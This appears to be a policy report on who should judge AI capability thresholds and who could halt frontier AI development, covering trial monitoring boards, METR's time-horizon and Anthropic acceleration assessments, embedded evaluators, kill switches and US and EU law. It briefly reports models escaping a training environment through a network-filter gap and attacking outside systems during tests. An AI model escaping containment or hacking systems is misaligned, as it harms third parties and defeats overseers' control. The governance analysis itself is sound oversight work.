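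People with no stake in a project can also judge it badly. An outsider will be blamed for a disaster after letting a dangerous model through, but loses nothing by stopping a harmless one. People who think most halts are unnecessary therefore fear that outside judges would be too cautious, and that nobody would speak for the patients or customers who had to wait.

Developers have the strongest case for running the tests and the weakest for setting the thresholds, which isn't urgent and requires little confidential information. The hardest job to assign is judging whether a threshold has been crossed, because the judge needs inside knowledge but must have no reason to prefer a particular answer.

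### What experts agree on

The survey by Schuett and colleagues found strong opposition to letting companies set thresholds alone. They invited 111 AI researchers and 268 members of an expert network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of these 379 people, 166 took part and 116 finished.

| Statement | Average agreement, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
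| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts agreed less about who should do the checking. A proposal to let outside auditors, accredited or not, verify crossings produced one of the five widest splits. Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of the total, were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, rating the idea 0.5 on average, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. They also agreed less that weak tests make capability thresholds hard to set and judge (0.67 against 1.46).

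Many respondents already worked on AI policy, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds were a good idea. The answers also date from autumn 2024, before any developer had publicly stopped a training run because of danger. They are good evidence that experts distrust a company as the sole judge of its own models, but they don't show who should judge instead.

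### The committees that monitor clinical trials

Medicine has let outsiders judge ongoing projects for decades. A large trial of a new treatment often has a data monitoring committee, a small group that periodically reviews the results and can recommend stopping. Its members usually include doctors who know the disease and at least one statistician, and sometimes an ethicist. They don't run the trial and should have no financial interest in its outcome, although the sponsor often chooses and pays them.

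A statistician outside the research team typically prepares the interim results. Only the committee, and not the patients' doctors or the sponsor's managers, sees how the groups of patients compare. If doctors learned halfway through that a new drug was slightly ahead, they might start steering patients towards it, and the rest of the trial would be much less useful.

The committee needs rules for stopping, because repeated checks produce false alarms. Suppose that a drug has no effect, and that a committee checks five times and stops whenever it sees a difference that chance would produce only one time in 20. It then has about a 14% chance of stopping wrongly at some point. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that are very strict at first and relax as results come in. For five equally spaced checks, they are roughly as follows:

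| Share of the planned results available | Stop only if chance would produce so large a difference less often than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 time in 200,000 |
| 40% | 1 time in 800 |
| 60% | 1 time in 120 |
| 80% | 1 time in 44 |
| 100% | 1 time in 24 |

These boundaries keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The researchers write them into the trial's plan before anyone has seen a result. The committee can still depart from them, for example because of an unexpected side effect. Its decision is formally advice to the sponsor, but a sponsor that ignored advice to stop would have to explain why to regulators and patients.

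### How a monitoring board stopped two trusted heart drugs

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors often prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, and assumed that this saved lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test that assumption. Some doctors were so sure the drugs worked that they thought it wrong to give anyone a placebo.

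The trial compared drug and placebo only in patients in whom a drug had already suppressed extra heartbeats, so by the usual measure the drugs worked in all of them. The planners had intended to test only whether the drugs helped, but the monitoring board added a threshold for harm before it looked at any results.

In April 1989 the board recommended stopping both drugs. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The final report, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, listed 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until the board stopped that too in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking it had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who were not.

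No single doctor could have noticed the danger, because the 78 deaths that led the board to act were spread across 27 centres, about three at each, among people already known to be at risk. An evaluator who works with several AI companies could have an advantage similar to the board's. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during tests, and an evaluator working with all three might have recognised a shared problem sooner.

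### Where the likeness fails

The board could compare deaths in two groups of patients who differed, apart from chance, only in what they took. Nobody can run a comparison like that for an AI catastrophe. Whoever judges whether an AI threshold has been crossed has to estimate the danger from test scores, which are subject to all the errors described earlier, and can't wait for 78 deaths to make the evidence clear.

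An AI company's own staff also cannot avoid seeing interim results. They need to use the model and study its failures to improve it, so they will always know more than the committee and know it sooner.

Stopping a drug trial also protects the patients in it, who go back to the usual treatment, but if one AI developer stops training, its rivals may carry on. Drug companies also have a strong reason to respect the committee, because they can't sell a product until a regulator has examined the trial. AI developers mostly face no such requirement.

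Setting thresholds in advance, including one for unwelcome results, should carry over better. But it requires something that whoever judges the AI thresholds can count as reliably as a trial board counts deaths.

### A proposal to halt at two months

One proposal would require a developer to halt when its model's time horizon passed two months. The time horizon, a METR measure, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. An independent body would decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. The rule's supporters consider OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement too late and too vague. They chose two months because a good researcher working without AI takes about that long to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. They admit that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, but care more about having a definite threshold.

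The rule has the advantage of turning an argument about when AI research counts as automated into a question about one number, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* already publishes that number for leading public models, so everyone could see the threshold approaching. The rule's supporters thought it was roughly two years away, with the horizon doubling about every three and a half months.

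The date when the two-month threshold is crossed depends on how the judges count hours and how fast the horizon doubles. A working month is about 167 hours, so the threshold is about 334 hours. With a doubling every 3.5 months, a model with a 20-hour horizon would reach it after four doublings, or 14 months. But if the judges counted every hour in two calendar months, the threshold would be about 1,460 hours, and the same model would take nearly 22 months to reach it. If the horizon doubled every two months instead, it would pass 334 hours in about eight months.

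Horizons this long are also hard to measure. Timing three people on each of 50 two-month tasks at $100 an hour would cost about $5 million and take at least two months. In its November 2026 update, METR added much longer tasks than before but estimated how long people would need for them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who produced the update, warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

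When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for 14 models moved somewhat, though generally within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). If an estimate is off by a factor of two, the halt comes one doubling time too early or too late, which is three and a half months at the pace the supporters assumed. The rule would have to specify whether the central estimate or one end of the range determines when the threshold is crossed.

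The assumption of steady doubling is also doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody can therefore safely predict when AI will reach a two-month horizon by extending the trend line.

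The most serious weakness is that a model can do well on METR's tasks and badly at real research. Computers can check the answers to many of the tasks, and developers can train models intensively on such work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap were the same at 50%, a model at the two-month line could manage only eight to ten hours of real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

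A developer might therefore have to halt long before its model could run a research project. Supporters of the rule can reply that halting too early is better than halting too late. They can also argue that a model that fails half of its two-month projects would still be enormously useful to a company that could run thousands of copies and keep the successes. But stopping all training is an expensive response to such an uncertain number, and the rule would have to specify the conditions for resuming work.

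The two-month line would probably work better as an alert threshold. Crossing it would automatically trigger an outside investigation into how much AI was actually speeding up the company's research. METR carried out such an investigation at Anthropic in 2026.

### How fast is Anthropic improving its models?

Anthropic and METR both judged whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for automated research.

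In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its work substantially, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

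METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November alongside a much larger investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working on the investigation full time and interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also studied the company's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

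Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. An important date for each model was the day most Anthropic employees could use it, since some models were never released to the public.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 |
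| The same analysis under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The overall judgement relied on evidence besides benchmarks, and not everyone on the METR team agreed with it.

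The threshold concerns progress due to AI, so METR also had to estimate how much of the recent acceleration AI had caused. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress was twice as fast and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, which is just under the threshold. But METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's February policy had used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress was slower in Anthropic's baseline period, the speed-up by the company's own definition would be larger. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

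METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The threshold does not measure that kind of speedup. METR had already objected, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, that a staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

Readers could check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish,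 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under its policy, either kind of evidence counts. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and says the findings didn't surprise him.

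Anthropic and METR both put the speed-up close to two but differed over how to describe it. Anthropic's staff had measured it about as well as anyone could, then gave the public only the more reassuring interpretation of an uncertain result. This suggests that companies are more likely to go wrong in declaring a result than in running the tests. A range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of the threshold of two. A developer with that result can answer "not yet" if it treats the threshold as uncrossed until someone proves otherwise, but would have to answer "yes" if it were required to rule out a crossing.

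Outside judgement had its own problems here. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so outsiders without access would probably have been too relaxed. The investigation was also slow, with METR publishing its view of the mid-July models almost four months later. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it would have made nearly eight months' worth of progress by then.

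### Evaluators inside the company

One way to make outside judgement faster is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier developer should have a team of them to check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how training affects a model's alignment. His plan did not give them the job of setting thresholds or the power to stop anything.

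Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was starting with METR. Six METR staff have company computers, a place to work, and almost as much freedom to use internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
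| Evaluators | METR, plus SecureBio and Accenture with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team (METR only) | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

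Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work full-time inside the largest American banks. The comparison fits in that both see how a company behaves between formal inspections. But bank examiners have a legal right to see the books and can't be sent away by the bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. However, METR publishes its findings, while bank examiners mostly keep theirs secret.

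Bank examiners also show how people who work alongside a company can come to see things its way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. He found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. The same could easily happen to AI evaluators who lack the legal powers and government salaries those officials had.

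*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a blog post written just after Amodei's proposal, argues that METR is already too close to AI developers. METR has about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands, and by its own account some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It refuses payment from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. The post also traces some of METR's grants indirectly to investors in Anthropic, and notes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside.

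METR has been open about most of this. It states on its home page that companies have provided access and tokens. It also disclosed, in a note at the top of METR (2026), that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text. METR's behaviour since the blog post appeared makes it hard to believe that it can't criticise Anthropic. Just as the company was selling shares to the public, METR reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

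Dependence on developers is more likely to affect what an evaluator investigates than what it writes. Sponsors also often appoint the members of a clinical trial's monitoring committee, but most members have other jobs and would lose little if the sponsor never asked them again. METR's research, by contrast, depends on access to a handful of companies. An evaluator in that position could become cautious about which documents it requests without ever changing a conclusion.

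Some remedies are fairly simple. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, moves the lead examiners at large banks to new posts every few years, and AI evaluators could rotate too. Developers could pay into a common fund that supports evaluators, so that none relied on a single company. Contracts could also require developers to announce and explain any decision to end an evaluator's access.

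The most demanding remedy is to publish the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's report and reach their own view without having to trust its judgement, only that it isn't lying. Readers could then tell careful evaluators from those that are friendly to the companies. She thought it too early to talk of auditing companies, because their safety claims are still too vague to confirm or refute. She wanted evaluators to produce new evidence instead.

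Six weeks later, METR's report on Anthropic fell well short of her standard. Anthropic's reason for the missing pages is hard to dismiss, because publishing them could increase the danger if they really would help other developers move faster. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of those pages without making them public. OpenAI has four evaluators and could try this by giving two of them the same question.

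## Who could be given the power to stop a project?

METR reported in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but no work stopped as a result. METR had no power to stop work, and Anthropic's policy required only a written case about the risk. Crossing a threshold leads to a halt only if someone has the authority to order one and a practical way to carry it out.

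### Boards and committees

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law puts the board of directors in charge of a company's business. Each board therefore already has the legal authority to stop any project at its company. It can order staff to stop a training run or cancel a release, and it can replace a chief executive who refuses.

A board that has the power to stop a project can still find it hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. As far as anyone has established, the dispute wasn't about a dangerous test result, but it showed that a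 board can't enforce an unpopular decision if the staff can all leave for a company that will let them continue the work.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a model's release. This power was one of the conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California set for consenting to the company's restructuring in October 2025. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns.

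These conditions are firmer than a company policy, because OpenAI can't drop them without answering to two state officials. But they spell out a power over releases, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Outsiders also can't tell how the committee uses its power. In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they hold special shares that let them elect and remove directors, eventually a majority of the board. If they thought a training run was too dangerous, they couldn't order a halt themselves and would have to persuade the directors or replace them. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust comes closest to a veto when Anthropic wants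 to go ahead largely because rivals pose the same risk anyway. The trustees must then approve the Risk Report, under a rule that Anthropic wrote and could change.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but investors would probably struggle to use the courts to stop it from halting a profitable project. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Delaware law protects their decision if they were well informed, had no personal conflict and acted within the bounds of reason. Shareholders can sue over this balance only if they own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

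The listing affects incentives more than legal powers. Managers can now see every day what investors think of their decisions, and employees can more easily estimate how much money a long halt would cost them. But securities law forbids a company to mislead its investors, which makes it riskier to hide a serious safety problem or an expensive pause. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Investors who bought shares after that warning would have little reason to complain that a halt surprised them.

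Altman has put off OpenAI's stock market listing until the company can "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder, whatever the law allows.

### Staff who report danger

A board can act only on the warnings that reach it. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An employee whose warnings are dismissed may want to go to the authorities, but could lose her job for it.

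California already protected employees who report that their company is breaking the law, but a dangerous project can be legal, as most frontier AI development is. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap by protecting staff who reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

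However, SB 53 gives this protection only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices the danger may not qualify. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover AI company employees generally when they report a serious danger to a government agency, even if nobody has broken a law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called this bill the gold standard and criticised a rival bill that protects only reports of lawbreaking.

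Whistleblower protection helps employees get information out of a company but doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. If an employee tells California's attorney general that a model in training is dangerous, SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to stop the training.

### Switching the models off

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its training environment through a gap it had found in the network filters, and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. An alarm went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported that staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm.

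OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November, describes a system that should do much better. It tracks every job in which a research model is producing output, whether for training, testing or processing data. It can stop the output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down, just as a train's air brakes come on when the air pressure drops.

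The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene. When an alarm went off on 27 June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the staff on call looked into it and let the test continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference.

People who have the means to stop a model also need the authority to do it. An engineer on a night shift will readily stop one small job, but she may hesitate to stop the company's largest training run unless her employer has told her that she may and that nobody will punish her for a false alarm. OpenAI's rule that teams should pause an activity if they can't clear an alert within 30 minutes helps, because it makes stopping the expected choice. But that rule covers security alarms, and an engineer who doubts whether a model should exist at all has no similar rule.

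A company's switch also works only on machines that the company controls. Large models run in data centres around the world, some of which belong to other firms, and engineers design these centres so that no single failure can bring the service down. A switch also can't prevent someone from running a stolen copy of the weights.

### What the law requires now

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its most serious risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must respond, for instance by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks. Each company defines "acceptable" for itself and judges whether its model meets that definition. OpenAI,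 Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The AI Act itself applies whether or not a company signs. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the European market. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run in California. It could still threaten to keep the finished model out of Europe, which might persuade a company to change how it trains the model.

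California's SB 53 doesn't give anyone the power to halt a project. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A company that breaks its own policy can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a model that had set off an alarm, delay cost $200 million, so the maximum fine for breaking a promise to halt would be half a percent of what the company saved. The company could also avoid the fine by changing its policy first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days, or by promising very little from the start. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with a cursory document.

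New York's RAISE Act is similar but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws. The version New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule.

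Illinois has passed a law that adds outside audits, which the developers will pay for. Bullock expects auditors to compete for this business by being lenient, and doubts that the state has the expertise to stop them.

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down completely, and the attorney general could have asked a court to intervene. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Two years later, after that summer's break-ins, he signed an executive order directing state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

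### The White House accord and the federal bills

President Trump's answer to the same incidents was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
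- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The accord at least brings bad news to directors who have the authority to act on it. But it doesn't require them to halt anything, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

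The Great American AI Act, the most developed federal bill, would go further, but it exists only as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office, into something close to a regulator with $100 million a year. The office would license auditors and set conflict-of-interest rules for them, and the auditors would regularly judge whether each developer's safeguards were adequate.

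As Bullock reads the draft bill, the office could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired an auditor and handed over its records might be free to ignore the auditor's conclusions. For three years, the bill would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI development, so it could remove existing rules without giving anyone the power to stop a project. Bullock opposed the draft because of its effect on state laws, but thought a version with narrower limits on the states would be an excellent first step. His main argument was that expertise takes years to build, so a government that waits for an emergency before hiring people who understand frontier models will have to act without them.

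In July, House members introduced some of the draft's audit and transparency rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Two other bills deal with shutdown directly. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House after the Hugging Face attack, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave that decision to the companies. It would ensure that they have a working switch, but most of the failures described in earlier sections came from the judgement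 of people who already had one.

### What Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic's position on government power has shifted several times in six months. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified them. It proposed compulsory outside tests for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, which would avoid the weakness of California's fixed fines.

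In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill set a much higher bar, allowing the government to block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a part of the bill that would override some state laws.

A court test of this kind would rule out most of the halts that early warnings are supposed to produce. On 7 August OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level, but a government lawyer with the same evidence could not have shown that a catastrophe was imminent. In the earlier example, the chance of a disaster as bad as COVID-19 after an alarm was about one in 21,000 (47% of one in 10,000). No judge would call such a disaster imminent, even though that chance was enough to justify a delay costing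 $200 million.

The high bar makes the power hard to abuse. But a court could instead apply a lower standard, such as requiring the government to have reasonable grounds to think that a developer's safeguards were inadequate. Judges could still throw out an order with no evidence behind it.

In November, Amodei again asked for more regulation, outlining a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Pacing would include compulsory halts to training or deployment. This is the only one of Anthropic's proposals that would clearly let someone outside a company stop a training run.

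The outline has little support in Washington so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that their leaders want a bill. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

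### Stopping a release without a new law

The US government has intervened despite the lack of a specific law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Claude Fable 5, because of a security vulnerability. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from public use. Officials also informally slowed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month.

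In August the leading developers agreed to let the government review their frontier models under a new voluntary framework, which the administration decided not to publish. Fortune (2026) reported that even the thresholds and the models covered were secret, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy. The secrecy makes it hard for companies that can't read the rules to prepare for a review.

These episodes show that a determined government can stop a release very quickly, and they are also the best illustration of the danger of letting it do so. An official who can halt a project can threaten to halt it to get something else. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. A government with broad power to block models could punish a company for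 its politics, favour its rivals, or keep the most capable systems for itself. Opponents of any power to halt projects can reasonably say that this danger is more familiar than a rogue AI, and that governments have often abused emergency powers.

The best reply is that the executive branch already uses such powers, with no law to restrain it. Bullock objects that the order against Fable 5 relied on legally doubtful authority not designed for AI, and gave Anthropic no proper process for defending itself. A statute could limit the power to named dangers, require officials to publish their reasons, guarantee a quick appeal, and make each order expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed it. Amodei's June proposal would do some of this by restricting the power to his four dangers and adding protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

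Such limits work only if officials respect them and judges can act in time. Someone who doubts both will still prefer to leave the decision with companies. But keeping the government out entirely is probably no longer an option in the United States, because officials have shown they will act when frightened enough.

### Asking a judge to halt development

Rather than wait for Congress, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI.

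A court order would bind the biggest American developers at the same time, so none of them would lose ground to the others by obeying. This would be a great advantage over a voluntary halt.

The suit is unlikely to get that far. California's unfair competition law normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm they fear has not happened yet. A warning about catastrophic risk is also not an admission of breaking the law. A judge who agreed with the campaigners would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, how much safety is enough, and when to lift the order. Courts are badly equipped to make those decisions without a statute. The case could still matter if it survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents about warnings that the companies ignored.

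### Licensing large training runs

Most of these powers apply once a model exists. Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before it started training. It would tell a regulator how large the training run would be, how it would secure the weights and what tests it would do during training. The regulator could refuse, attach conditions, or suspend the licence if a test went badly. Governments license the handling of nuclear materials in roughly this way. Amodei thinks the most powerful models may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

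A licence needs a clear trigger, and American bills usually use the number of calculations in the training run. The best-known figure, 10²⁶, comes from President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report larger runs until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU uses 10²⁵, and a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach it.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much power. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that. With 100,000 of these chips, a run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 29 days. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. A regulator could look for sites using that much power, ask chipmakers and cloud companies who their large customers are, and compare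 the answers with its list of licences.

Smaller clusters are easier to miss but much slower. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 289 days. But training methods keep improving, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match the same model two years later with an eighth of the calculations, and 10,000 chips would need only 36 days. The run would also fall well below the 10²⁶ limit. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then cover more and more companies that pose little danger.

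A developer could get a licence for a modest training run and then make the model far more dangerous through post-training. The licence would have to cover post-training too, and inspectors would need access inside the company to check it.

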